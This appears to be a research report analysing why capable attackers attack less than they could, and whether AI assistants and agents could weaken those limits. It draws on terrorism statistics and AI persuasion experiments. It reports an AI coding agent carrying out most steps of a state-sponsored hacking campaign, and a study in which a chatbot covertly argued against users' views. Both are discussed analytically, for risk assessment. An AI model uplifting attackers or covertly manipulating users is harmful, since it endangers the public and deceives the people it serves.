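# What Restrains Capable Attackers, and Which of These Limits AI Could Weaken

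## What limits an attacker who has the means?

Most research on political violence is about attacks that took place. A smaller body of work, spread over terrorism studies, the history of weapons programmes and the study of covert organisations, examines why people, groups and states that have money, materials and information attack far less often, and do far less damage, than they could. AI systems supply information to anyone who asks and increasingly carry out work as well, so it now matters in practice whether more information and labour would remove the limits on attackers.

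The simplest attacks need very little. In June 2017 three men drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then attacked people with knives. Days later, in RAND's *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks Like the One in London?* (2017), the terrorism researcher Brian Michael Jenkins noted that vehicles, knives and crowded streets are available everywhere, and that al-Qaeda and Islamic State (ISIS) were both urging followers to use them. Jenkins estimated from opinion polls that about 60,000 men in the United States might view violent jihadists favourably, yet only 25 homegrown jihadists had attacked there in the nearly sixteen years since 9/11. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland whose database covers attacks worldwide since 1970, also finds that terrorism is very rare in most places and times. "It is hard to explain why stuff doesn't happen," Jenkins wrote. This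 difficulty applies throughout the subject, because an attack that never took place seldom leaves a record of what stopped it.

### Capability, and what remains once an attacker has it

*Capability* means the information, money, materials and tools that an attack requires. A *bottleneck* is a requirement whose shortage limits the number or severity of attacks. Capability is sometimes the bottleneck, most obviously for nuclear weapons, since hardly anyone outside a state can get the material, but it is not the bottleneck for an attack with a van and a knife. The limits that remain once an attacker has capability are *non-capability bottlenecks*, which fall into five categories: willingness, secrecy, coordination, insiders and tacit knowledge.

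*Willingness* is readiness to carry out an attack, as distinct from holding radical opinions or approving of violence. Jenkins considers it a major limit, arguing that only a tiny fraction of people with extremist views ever act on them. Around 2010, jihadist ideologues urged followers to give up ambitious bombings for simple armed assaults. RANE's *The shift in terrorist strategy to encouraging simple attacks* (2014) reports that its analyst had expected tactics to change accordingly, but that four years later there had been only a few such attacks, including shootings in Frankfurt, Toulouse and Brussels.

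*Secrecy* is the need to keep a plan hidden until it is too late to stop, and every purchase or conversation puts it at risk. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a French far-right extremist who went to Ukraine in 2015 with money and a list of intended targets, and tried to buy weapons from a serviceman. The serviceman told Ukraine's security service, which let the sale go ahead under its control and arrested the buyer at the border in 2016.

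*Coordination* is the work of getting several people or organisations to do their parts and keep doing them. Kempkey and colleagues use the example of Iran's network of allied armed groups across the Middle East, which took four decades of training, weapons deliveries and funding to build and which money alone would not have produced in one decade.

An *insider* is someone who misuses their authorised access to a target or helps others misuse it. Some attacks require one. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, though the suspect died before any trial.

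*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people gain through practice or from colleagues and that is hard to write down. Mexican cartels were already using drones in attacks when reports appeared in 2025 that operatives linked to Latin American cartels had joined Ukraine's legion of foreign volunteers to learn how to fly them in combat. Kempkey and colleagues note that Ukrainian counterintelligence was still investigating the allegation at the time. If it is true, the cartels were willing to send people into a war to learn skills they could not get from a manual.

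Tacit knowledge is hard to classify because it is a kind of ability, and in ordinary speech someone who lacks the skill to do a thing is not capable of it. This report separates it from capability because information and money do not provide it directly. A group can buy equipment and download a description of a procedure in one afternoon and still fail at the procedure for years. It can try to recruit someone who already has the skill, but then it must find that person, win them over and trust them, which creates problems of secrecy and coordination. The distinction matters more with AI. An AI system plainly supplies information, but whether it can also supply some of what people normally learn by working alongside a colleague is a separate question. Grouping tacit knowledge with information would settle that question by definition.

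The five limits are also hard to tell apart in the historical record. Kempkey and colleagues point out that decades of freely available bomb-making manuals produced no surge in sophisticated attacks, and they conclude that difficulty of execution must have been the main limit. They may be right, but there would also have been no surge if very few readers of those manuals wanted to attack anyone. The rarity of such attacks shows that something holds attackers back, but not what. Telling the limits apart requires more detailed evidence, such as plots that failed at a known point or programmes that lacked only experienced staff.

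### Lone attackers, groups and state services

Much of the apparent disagreement about which limit matters most arises because writers have different attackers in mind. Jenkins, thinking of attacks with vans and knives, holds that the only requirement is someone prepared to kill. Seven years earlier, after a failed car bombing in Times Square, the security technologist Bruce Schneier had stressed in *Why Aren't There More Terrorist Attacks?* that terrorism is hard. He wrote that "the actual attack is the easiest part" and that the difficulty is in assembling the people, the plot and the materials without a mistake. Schneier was writing mainly about organised groups attempting something large, and he acknowledges this at the end of the essay, where he describes terrorism as easy for a loner but hard for al-Qaeda's representative.

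A lone attacker is limited mostly by willingness, because there are no accomplices to coordinate and a short, simple plan gives the police little to find. Lack of skill is the next most important limit. A person working alone has nobody to learn from, which helps keep such attacks simple. But attackers work alone partly because of the need for secrecy. Jenkins argues that would-be jihadists in the United States are wary of recruiting anyone who might be an informant or undercover officer, and that this fear keeps conspiracies tiny. Some of the people counted as lone attackers in the statistics may have wanted accomplices but been afraid to recruit them.

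Groups can divide the work and train their members, but doing so exposes them to detection. Their main limits are the need for secrecy and the need to coordinate, which conflict with each other. To keep members to the plan, a leader has to meet, message and check on them, and investigators can discover each contact. Limiting contact to stay hidden means losing control over what members do. This conflict is called the *security-control trade-off*.

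Unwillingness also restrains groups, though it takes a different form from an individual's reluctance to kill. Kempkey and colleagues, drawing on research by the political scientist James Piazza, note that organisations with close ties to a local population depend on it for recruits, resources and legitimacy, which indiscriminate slaughter would put at risk. Later events undercut Schneier's earlier explanation that, after 9/11, small attacks no longer impressed al-Qaeda's supporters enough to be worth the trouble. Both al-Qaeda and ISIS went on to call for such attacks, but they lacked people to carry them out.

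State services, meaning intelligence agencies and the military units that work with them, have trained staff and money, and they don't need to hide from the police at home. They are the clearest case of a *sophisticated attacker*, a term that also covers well-resourced groups and trained individuals who can plan and carry out a complex operation. The main limit on a state is its willingness to attack, which depends on what it expects the victim to do in return. That expectation depends on *attribution*, which means establishing who was responsible for an attack. A state can distance itself by acting through a *proxy*, a person or group that carries out the operation on its behalf, but it then takes on some of the coordination problems of a covert group, as the forty years Iran has spent building its network suggest.

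Insiders matter more to all three when the target is better protected. A pedestrian street has no insiders. At the other extreme, a 2024 US National Academies study of nuclear terrorism, quoted by Kempkey and colleagues, concluded that a terrorist organisation could not carry out a nuclear attack unless a state was complicit, its controls failed or the state itself failed.

### AI assistants, AI agents and uplift

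An *AI assistant* answers and advises while a human acts, whereas an *AI agent* carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent as making plans, adapting when outcomes are uncertain, and acting on its surroundings, for instance by creating files, doing things on the web or delegating tasks to other agents. The same underlying model can serve in either role, but the role changes who does the work and therefore which of an attacker's limits the system could affect.

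*Uplift* is the improvement in a person's performance that AI access brings over a stated baseline, usually internet access alone. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define an uplift study accordingly, as a comparison of how people do at a task with an AI system and how they do without it. The baseline is essential. A person who gets from a chatbot what a search engine would have turned up in the same time has had help, but no uplift. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets the idea out as a formula, which in simpler notation reads:

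$$E = f(U, M, X)$$

$U$ is what the user can do unaided, $M$ is what the AI system can do, and $X$ is any outside access they have, such as tools. The function $f$ combines these into $E$, what the user can do with the AI's help. Nobody has calibrated $f$, and $E$ can be lower than $U$ if the model is unreliable.

The formula is useful mainly as a warning about how to read results. Because the user's own ability is one of the inputs, uplift measured among beginners does not carry over to trained professionals, who may gain less because they already know the material, or more because they can spot errors. An uplift study also measures performance at a task the researchers have set. Willingness is held fixed because the participants have agreed to take part, and nobody is trying to catch them while they work. Even a large measured uplift is therefore direct evidence about capability and perhaps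 tacit knowledge, but does not show that the other limits have weakened.

Agents have improved very fast. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour. By September, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Agents are less dependable without human direction. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and fail 75% of complex coding tasks of one kind. The evaluation organisation METR tracks progress by a "50% time horizon", the human completion time of software tasks that a model solves half the time (Fithian, *On the estimation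 and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). That is a generous standard for an operation that gets only one attempt. METR's November update found continued rapid gains on tasks where a computer can check the answer and weaker results on tasks that take judgement (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). On one judgement task, however, the newest models had moved from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it within a year.

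### Three effects AI can have on a limit

AI can weaken a limit without removing it. Kempkey and colleagues point out that, unlike a manual, a human mentor can answer an attacker's questions, but talking to one risks exposure. An AI assistant offers some of the mentor's flexibility without bringing a second person into the plot. They call a near-term rise in attackers' success rate only "a realistic possibility", because carrying out an attack still depends on human skill and on staying hidden. They also find little evidence that AI help in plots recorded in 2025 achieved much more than older methods would have.

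AI can also make a limit irrelevant by doing the work that the limit applied to. Trustworthy accomplices are still hard to find, but an attacker who can use AI instead doesn't need them. The clearest example so far comes from hacking. According to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against 30 entities around the world in September 2025, and that 80% to 90% of the operations ran without human intervention. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded. A state-sponsored group presumably had hackers already, so the case shows AI replacing labour more than it shows AI helping an attacker get past a limit that had stopped them. The effect is much smaller outside computer networks. Kempkey and colleagues judge that agents are least developed in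 physical deployment, and note that agents cannot currently get through purchase screening or robust physical security on their own.

Lastly, AI can create a new limit, and the best-documented one is the AI provider's record of users' conversations. In March 2026 a 25-year-old man in Florida began writing to ChatGPT about a break-up, and he was soon threatening to kill his former girlfriend. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office, and police arrested him in May. He pleaded guilty in August. *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a USA Today report, adds that OpenAI still rarely goes to the police unprompted. These records are more often used after the fact, and IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026) describes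 a growing number of US court cases that cite chatbot conversations.

One use of AI can have several of these effects at once. Anthropic could describe the Chinese operation because the group had run it on Anthropic's own product. The Florida case complicates the claim by Kempkey and colleagues that an AI assistant lets a plotter work without exposing the plot to another person. The plotter has no accomplice who might turn informer, but the company that runs the assistant may read the conversation. How far that deters anyone is unknown. The man in Florida wrote out his threats plainly over many weeks, which a professional backed by an intelligence service would be unlikely to do.

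## Why do so few people and groups attempt attacks within their reach?

Jenkins's count of 25 homegrown attackers in the United States leaves out people who plotted but never attacked. *The Origins of America's Jihadists* (Jenkins, 2017) includes them, listing 86 plots and 22 attacks by 178 people between 9/11 and early June 2017, or about 11 people a year. Jenkins estimated that there were 60,000 sympathisers, which gives one attacker for every 2,400 sympathisers and one plotter or attacker for every 340. Both ratios are rough, and the share who acted is probably smaller. The 60,000 describes a single moment, whereas the 178 accumulated over nearly sixteen years, when many others must have held the same views for a time.

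Newer figures are similar in scale. *Jihadist Terrorism in the United States*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), lists 27 jihadist attacks and 46 disrupted plots from 2013 to 2019, but only 8 attacks and 10 disrupted plots from 2020 to New Year's Day 2025, when a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. Axios' *Study* (2025) cites a CSIS data set of 750 US attacks and plots, covering all motives, between 1994 and July 2025, or about 24 a year.

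Zoschak and Keneally (2026) give the highest recent count in *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US*, written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which monitors extremism. They found 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in 2025, involving 92 people. The attacks killed 50 people, about four times as many as in 2024. Their definition is broad and includes violence with signs of online radicalisation even where they found no clear ideology, as in 32 of the 74 cases. In January 2025 they also began using a better system for finding incidents, which may explain some of the rise. Even so, 92 people is a tiny number in a country of more than 300 million.

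The sociologist Charles Kurzman studies this rarity, notably in the book *The Missing Martyrs*. Kurzman's *Muslim-American Involvement with Violent Extremism, 2001-2025* (2026) counts 159 deaths in the United States from Muslim-American extremism since 9/11, against 399,067 murders. *Why Is It So Hard to Find a Suicide Bomber These Days?* (Kurzman 2011) calculates that Islamist terrorist groups with global aims had recruited fewer than one in 15,000 Muslims worldwide over a quarter of a century. By contrast, the military wing of Hamas reportedly grew to about one in every hundred residents of Gaza after the group took over the territory in 2007. Willingness to fight therefore varies enormously with the cause and the place, though this comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat because Hamas governed Gaza and its recruits had no local police to fear.

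### Radical opinions and violent acts

In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) describe radical opinion and radical action as two separate pyramids. The opinion pyramid rises from people indifferent to a cause, through sympathisers and those who think violence justified, to those who feel a personal moral duty to use it. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to those who attack civilians. Someone can be at the top of one and the bottom of the other, and can skip levels in either.

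Polls allow a rough comparison between radical opinion and action. At least 5% of Muslims in the United States and Britain told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified, which projects to about 50,000 adults in each country. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that perhaps hundreds of people in either country took jihadist action, and conclude that 99% of those with radical ideas never act. The gap persists even among people with the most radical opinions. Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) report that about 3% of US Muslims agreed in repeated polls that jihad is a personal moral obligation, although some may have had the word's non-violent meanings in mind.

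This gap also exists outside terrorism. McCauley and Moskalenko cite surveys in which about 45% of college students reported suicidal thoughts but only 5% had ever attempted suicide, and in which up to 91% reported thoughts of killing someone. People also join violent groups before they share the ideology, out of love, boredom, or a desire for status or revenge, and some never adopt it. Propaganda or a persuasive AI system could therefore change opinions without causing more attacks.

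Kurzman adds several reasons why support for al-Qaeda yielded so few recruits. Most Muslims oppose attacks on civilians, but this is only part of the explanation, because even 10% of a billion people would be a vast pool. Much of the remaining support was shallow, a matter of fashion and defiance. One online discussion admiring a story about Osama bin Laden's childhood included commenters whose profile pictures he would have found indecent. People who wanted an Islamic state could instead join local movements such as the Taliban, which had no interest in attacking the West, or religious parties that contested elections.

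McCauley and Moskalenko suggest that means and opportunity may explain better than motive why so few people with radical opinions act. Their example is Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian who wrote jihadist polemics online for months but did nothing more until Jordanian intelligence sent him to Pakistan, where he got the chance to bomb a CIA base across the border in Afghanistan. Kurzman describes a less capable attacker, Mohammed Taheri-Azar, a University of North Carolina graduate who wanted to fight abroad but was put off by visa restrictions. He also gave up on buying a handgun because the permit required three friends to vouch for his character. In 2006 he drove a rented car into students on campus, injuring nine but killing none. These small obstacles changed what he did and probably saved lives, but they did not stop him from attacking. Lack of means therefore cannot explain much of why so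 few people with radical opinions attempt simple attacks.

### Reluctance to kill, die or go to prison

Researchers have much less direct evidence about people who come close to violence and stop. In the RAND commentary on London Bridge, Jenkins argued that it is hard for distant recruiters to talk unreceptive people into murder, especially when the attacker is likely to die too. He also thought the internet works against recruiters in one way, because followers can boast and threaten online, feel they have taken part, and then switch off the computer.

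Killing seems to be a separate threshold from other violence. Busher, Holbrook and Macklin (2018), in *The internal brakes on violent escalation*, suggest that the step from causing serious injury to causing death is generally harder than the step from fists to blunt weapons. They infer this mainly from how few groups are prepared to kill, so it is a weak explanation of why so few groups kill. Individual cases are more persuasive. In 2001 al-Qaeda supplied two British-born men with bombs for attacks on airliners. Richard Reid tried to carry out his attack on a flight to the United States. Saajid Badat backed out, as he later admitted. Badat had the weapon and an organisation behind him, so a lack of capability does not explain why he didn't attack.

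The personal consequences are severe. *Paths to Destruction* (Jenkins, 2020) reports that 70% of the American jihadists it studied had gone to prison, and that at least half of those who left to join groups abroad had died. Kurzman thinks that prison and death cannot deter committed terrorists, and McCauley and Moskalenko describe one type of lone attacker as depressed, isolated and with little to lose. Fear of the consequences presumably deters some of the much larger number of people who might otherwise drift towards violence. It did not deter Mohamed Bailor Jalloh, who was sentenced to eleven years in prison in 2017 for trying to support ISIS. According to the ADL, an American organisation that tracks extremism, Jalloh left prison in late 2024 and later killed an instructor in a classroom at Old Dominion University in Virginia.

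### Supporters a group cannot afford to lose

A group that attacks risks its supporters' approval as well as its members' lives and liberty. Drake (1996) argues in *The factors which influence the selection of physical targets by terrorist groups*, a doctoral thesis based on terrorist groups throughout history, that ideology first determines whom a group regards as a legitimate target, and strategy then narrows the choice to targets worth attacking. Supporters' opinions, security measures and the group's own abilities limit the choice further. The limit set by supporters' opinions fits Piazza's point about groups with close ties to a local population.

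There is good evidence that mass killing lowers public approval of the group responsible. Kurzman reports that Jordanians' positive attitudes to al-Qaeda fell by two-thirds after terrorists bombed a wedding reception in Amman, and that Moroccans' confidence in bin Laden halved after a café bombing in Casablanca. Busher and colleagues describe veterans of Algeria's civil war who warned other jihadists that excessive violence would lose them public support. The polls cannot show how much the fall in approval reduced recruitment, because so few of those who approve of a group ever join it.

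Some militants draw a different lesson. The al-Qaeda strategist Abu Bakr Naji wanted more violence, to "drag the masses into battle". The CSIS brief argues that jihadist groups with abstract goals, such as punishing enemies or bringing about the apocalypse, are more drawn to mass killing than groups that use violence to achieve something concrete. Concern for a constituency therefore does far more to restrain a movement that wants to govern a particular population than one that claims to speak for a worldwide community of believers.

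Fear of a public backlash restrains lone attackers least, and some now have an audience that rewards violence. Zoschak and Keneally's largest identifiable category in their 2025 data is what they call subcultures of nihilistic violence, which accounted for 16 of the 74 incidents. These are online communities that admire violence for its own sake, and some of them expect violent acts from anyone who wants to belong. Attackers from these communities killed six people in 2025. Zoschak and Keneally judge attackers from ideological movements to be significantly more sophisticated, so the people with the least reason to fear a backlash have not, so far, been the most capable.

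### Arguments for restraint inside violent groups

Busher and colleagues write that "most groups do less violence than they are capable of." They studied three very different movements: jihadists in Britain and abroad, the British extreme right in the 1990s, and animal liberation activists in Britain from the 1970s. In each, they looked for cases where members had warned against escalation, tried to prevent it or punished it afterwards. They call these practices *internal brakes* and sort them into five kinds by the reasoning behind them.

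Strategic brakes are arguments that violence will fail or bring repression. In the 1990s, many members of the British National Party (BNP) came to believe they could not beat their anti-fascist opponents on the street, and the party turned towards elections. Moral brakes are rules about whom it is right to attack. In 2013, for example, al-Qaeda's leader Ayman al-Zawahiri issued guidelines that ruled out attacks on whole categories of people except under specific conditions. Other brakes depend on how the group sees itself. After animal liberation activists set fire to a pub and endangered bystanders, the movement's support organisation withheld the money it usually gave to activists facing trial, and no similar attacks followed.

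Of the last two kinds, one arises when members refuse to treat everyone on the other side as an enemy, and so question whether a given person deserves to be attacked. Some on the extreme right sometimes distinguished between left-wing militants and people selling left-wing newspapers, and attacks on the newspaper sellers caused a moral crisis for some of the attackers. The other kind is organisational, because a shift to violence changes who has power within a movement. The BNP helped create a violent wing, Combat 18, to protect itself, then found that the group was damaging the party's reputation and slipping out of the leadership's control. Combat 18 later spent much of its energy on internal feuds, one of which ended in murder.

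These brakes often fail. Al-Qaeda's leaders tried and failed to rein in Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, their commander in Iraq. The British group Al-Muhajiroun had been reluctant to endorse violence at home, but its activists later treated ISIS's declaration of a caliphate as religious authority for it. Busher and colleagues say that their typology describes brakes but does not measure how well they work. They also warn that frequent arguments for restraint may be a bad sign, because they can mean that a movement is about to split over violence. A follow-up article, *How the “Internal Brakes” on Violent Escalation Work and Fail* (Busher, Holbrook and Macklin, 2023), relates the brakes to the wider course of a conflict and to individual members' decisions. The case studies show that restraint from within is common and sometimes changes what groups do, but they do not estimate how many attacks it has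 prevented.

### Does attacking civilians work?

Some statistics support the strategic argument for restraint. The political scientist Max Abrahms examined 28 well-known terrorist campaigns and found that attacks on civilians did not achieve the group's stated policy goals in any of them. *Terrorism Is Not About Terror*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, compares that result with a study by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki of 648 groups active between 1968 and 2006, of which 4% obtained their strategic demands. The two results are compatible, because zero successes in a random sample of 28 would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 10%, though Abrahms chose prominent cases rather than a random sample.

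Critics of Abrahms have objected most to his definition of success. Robert Pape, who studied suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2001, counted partial concessions as well as full victories and concluded that about half of the campaigns had won something. Others point to the Madrid train bombings of March 2004, after which Spanish voters elected a government that withdrew the country's troops from Iraq. It is also unclear whether attacking civilians causes groups to fail, because weak groups may attack civilians when they can do little else, and may have failed whatever they did. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to address this by comparing 323 violent and non-violent campaigns while holding tactical differences constant, and still found that avoiding violence raised the odds of government concessions. But they counted attacks on soldiers as violence too, so their result is not specifically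 about terrorism.

Even if Abrahms is right, poor results can restrain only people who care about results, and the groups in these samples all used violence anyway. Abrahms explains this by arguing that people join terrorist organisations mainly for the company of other members, and only second for the political programme. Gwern agrees. If so, the low success rate helps to explain why most activists with serious political aims choose other methods, but it has little influence on those who have already joined for company.

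### Unwillingness or policing?

A rival explanation is that many people try to attack and the police stop them. RAND's *Effective Police Work, Lack of Local Muslim Support Limit Danger* (2010) summarises an earlier study in which Jenkins attributed the low level of homegrown terrorism to good intelligence work and to a Muslim community unsympathetic to calls for violence. In 2017 he called the record since 9/11 "a remarkable intelligence and law enforcement success". Kurzman gives most of the credit to the millions of Muslims who ignored the call to attack, because fewer than 200 Muslim Americans had joined violent plots in the decade after 9/11, and most of those plots were overseas.

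Jenkins's figures allow a rough division of the credit:

$$\text{attackers} = N \times p \times q$$

Here $N$ is the number of men with sympathetic views (60,000), $p$ is the share of them who joined a plot or attack (178, or 0.3%), and $q$ is the share of those 178 who attacked (25, or 14%). If the police had stopped nobody and every plotter had attacked, there would have been 178 attackers over the period instead of 25, about seven times as many. If all 60,000 had been willing, there would have been hundreds of times as many plotters, so most of the reduction happens before there is any plot for the police to find.

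This rough calculation overstates the effect of policing to the extent that some plots would have come to nothing anyway, or would not have gone far without an undercover officer. It understates the effect because fear of arrest helps keep $p$ low. It also counts people but leaves out the scale of what they planned. Jihadist attacks in the United States killed about five people on average, but the man who tried to blow up Northwest Airlines Flight 253 in 2009 could have killed 289. Stopping a few plots of that size may save more lives than stopping all the small ones.

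Changes over time also suggest that willingness is the main limit on how often people attack. Attempts of every kind became rarer after ISIS lost its territory. If better policing had caused the fall in attacks, we would expect the share of attempts disrupted to rise, but according to the CSIS brief, police disrupted 63% of jihadist plots and attacks between 2013 and 2019 and 56% from 2020 onwards. CSIS thinks that events such as the declaration of the caliphate in 2014 move people to act, and that nothing comparable has happened since. It adds that policing may now deter more people from plotting, which would also lower the number of attempts without raising the share disrupted.

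Policing depends partly on people's unwillingness to attack, because much of what the police know comes from people who reject violence. CSIS notes that Muslim Americans alerted the authorities to many of the plots the FBI disrupted. They had also reported the man who killed 49 people at the Pulse nightclub in Orlando in 2016, years before he attacked, and the FBI had investigated him.

### Groups that did seek mass death

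Al-Qaeda is the strongest evidence that unwillingness doesn't explain everything, since its leaders plainly wanted to kill as many Americans as they could. Jenkins lists eleven plots between 2001 and 2017 that foreign-based jihadists aimed at the United States, some of them poorly documented. None succeeded. In five, police or intelligence services discovered the plan, in one case because the bomber was a double agent. In two, the attacker boarded an aircraft but failed to destroy it. Only two plots seem to have ended by choice. One was Badat's, and the other was a 2003 plan for a chemical attack on New York's subways, which al-Qaeda's second-in-command reportedly called off for reasons that remain unclear. Detection and technical failure therefore stopped most of these plots by people already committed to mass killing.

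Yet willing people were scarce even there. Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the 9/11 attacks, boasted that al-Qaeda was never short of volunteers for suicide missions, but he put their number at "scores" and complained that it was hard to find any who knew the West. According to US officials whom Kurzman quotes, al-Qaeda used 19 hijackers because that was the most he could find and send, and it dropped a simultaneous attack on the West Coast for lack of qualified people. Some of this evidence comes from interrogations in which the CIA used torture, so it may be unreliable. If it is accurate, al-Qaeda was limited by a shortage of people who were both willing and suitable.

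Some researchers set willingness aside. Semmelbeck (2020), in *The Illicit Business of Terrorism*, assumes that any active terrorist group is willing to attack and explains the danger it poses by its resources and organisation. Using data on a network of 205 cooperating groups, she finds that groups benefit from cooperating with well-connected partners. This approach is sensible for groups that already exist, and it does not conflict with Kurzman's because it leaves out everyone who never formed or joined a group.

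The same distinction applies to the strongest recent case for counterterrorism. CSIS's *Adapting to the New Terrorism Landscape 25 Years After 9/11*, by Riley McCabe, argues that American measures after 2001 made it far harder for foreign organisations to attack, and that this is largely why lone actors dominate today. Lone actors are harder to spot than organisations, but they kill far fewer people. On this evidence, attacks are rare mainly because few people are willing to carry them out, and policing better explains why the attacks that do happen are small.

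### What foiled plots can and cannot settle

A foiled plot shows that at least one person was prepared to go beyond talk, or appeared to be. Counts of foiled plots also limit how many determined attackers there can be. Someone who means to attack, and whom neither the police nor their own incompetence stops, will eventually be recorded as an attacker. If there were a large hidden population of determined people held back only by the police, there would be many more attacks on record or, if the police caught nearly all of them, an enormous number of foiled plots.

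The response to 9/11 was a crude test of whether many attackers were waiting in the United States. Jenkins recounts that the authorities detained about 6,000 people in the following months, largely because of their nationality, religion and sex, and uncovered no new terrorist plot. In 2003 the director of the FBI told Congress that he strongly suspected several hundred extremists in the country of links to al-Qaeda. Kurzman counts about a dozen people convicted of such links in the five years after the attacks. Profiling is a poor way to search, and Kurzman concedes that others may have been in hiding, deported or jailed for different offences, but the authorities found nothing to suggest that thousands of attackers were waiting.

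Comparing plots can also show which kinds are easier to detect. In the CSIS data for the past 20 years, 4 of the 23 jihadist plots (17%) in which someone had direct contact with a foreign terrorist group ended in an attack, compared with 43 of 106 (41%) without such contact. The most likely reason is that contact with known terrorists exposes a plotter to surveillance. The numbers are small, though, and plots with foreign contact may also have failed more often because they were more ambitious.

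No count of plots can show how many people considered an attack and dropped the idea unobserved. Some will have recoiled from killing, some lost interest, and some suspected that a new friend was an informant. The data cannot distinguish between these reasons, and the third is both a success for the police and a case of unwillingness. It is also unknown how many of the foiled plots would have become attacks, though Jenkins accepts that some would not have. Because the plots on record are the ones that police found, they probably over-represent people who talked about their plans to friends, relatives or undercover officers.

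## Can AI make people more willing to attack?

When so few people are willing to attack, a small change in willingness could greatly change the number of attacks. By Jenkins's figures, about 0.3% of American sympathisers with violent jihadism joined a plot or attack in the sixteen years after 9/11. If the share had been 0.4%, there would have been about 60 more plotters and attackers, an increase of roughly a third.

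AI might make people more willing to attack by persuading them that violence is right, by keeping them company when they are isolated and approving of their plans, or by letting them hand a harmful act to a machine and so feel less responsible for it. Researchers have studied persuasion in large experiments, but none of those experiments concerned violence. The evidence on companionship is mostly individual cases, and the evidence on handing over harmful acts comes from experiments on cheating.

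### Persuasion by chatbots

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people, and found that AI was more persuasive than every group of humans. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Conversations in the first experiment lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders could win prizes, up to £1,000 for the experts, and the debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them.

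| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion they achieved, against control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

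The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to an AI or to a fundraiser whose firm had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence. Most of these effects faded. Among people the researchers contacted again, after a median of ten months, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers detected no effect on a new decision to give.

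All of these people had agreed to a conversation about the subject. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to find its own chances to raise its subject. They recruited 3,160 registered voters in three US states to use an assistant built for the study. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants received a version instructed to argue discreetly against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation allowed. The others kept the normal version, and some had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

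Eight weeks of discreet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. One reason for the difference is that the subject seldom came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of the people with the altered assistant never saw it mention basic income. But this explains only part of the difference, because the estimated effect on those who did receive the argument was just 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is evidently much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users also rated the altered assistant as more biased and were less inclined to keep using it.

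AI is therefore very persuasive with people who are willing to discuss a subject with it, but it has trouble reaching everyone else. This is a serious obstacle for a propagandist who hopes to radicalise the general public. It matters less with someone who is already curious about a violent movement and might seek out the conversation.

### From changed opinions to violence

Most people with radical opinions never act on them, so a change in opinion is weak evidence of a change in willingness to attack. Giving part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity is a form of action, but it is legal, admired and costs at most a pound, while an attacker risks prison or death. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that AI's effects on attitudes were uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour, and that information-dense conversations were less effective at producing political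 action than at changing minds.

To radicalise a sympathiser, a chatbot would also have to strengthen a view the person already holds. Velez and colleagues instead had their chatbot argue against what people already thought, and in the British experiments AI's lead was largest among people who began by disagreeing. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested both effects and found that conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days, with no evidence that they could raise it. The study covered topics such as housing and immigration and used GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so newer systems may do better. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive messages moderated some people's views but had weaker and less consistent effects on how they treated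 political opponents, so hostility towards the other side seems to be partly separate from opinions about policy.

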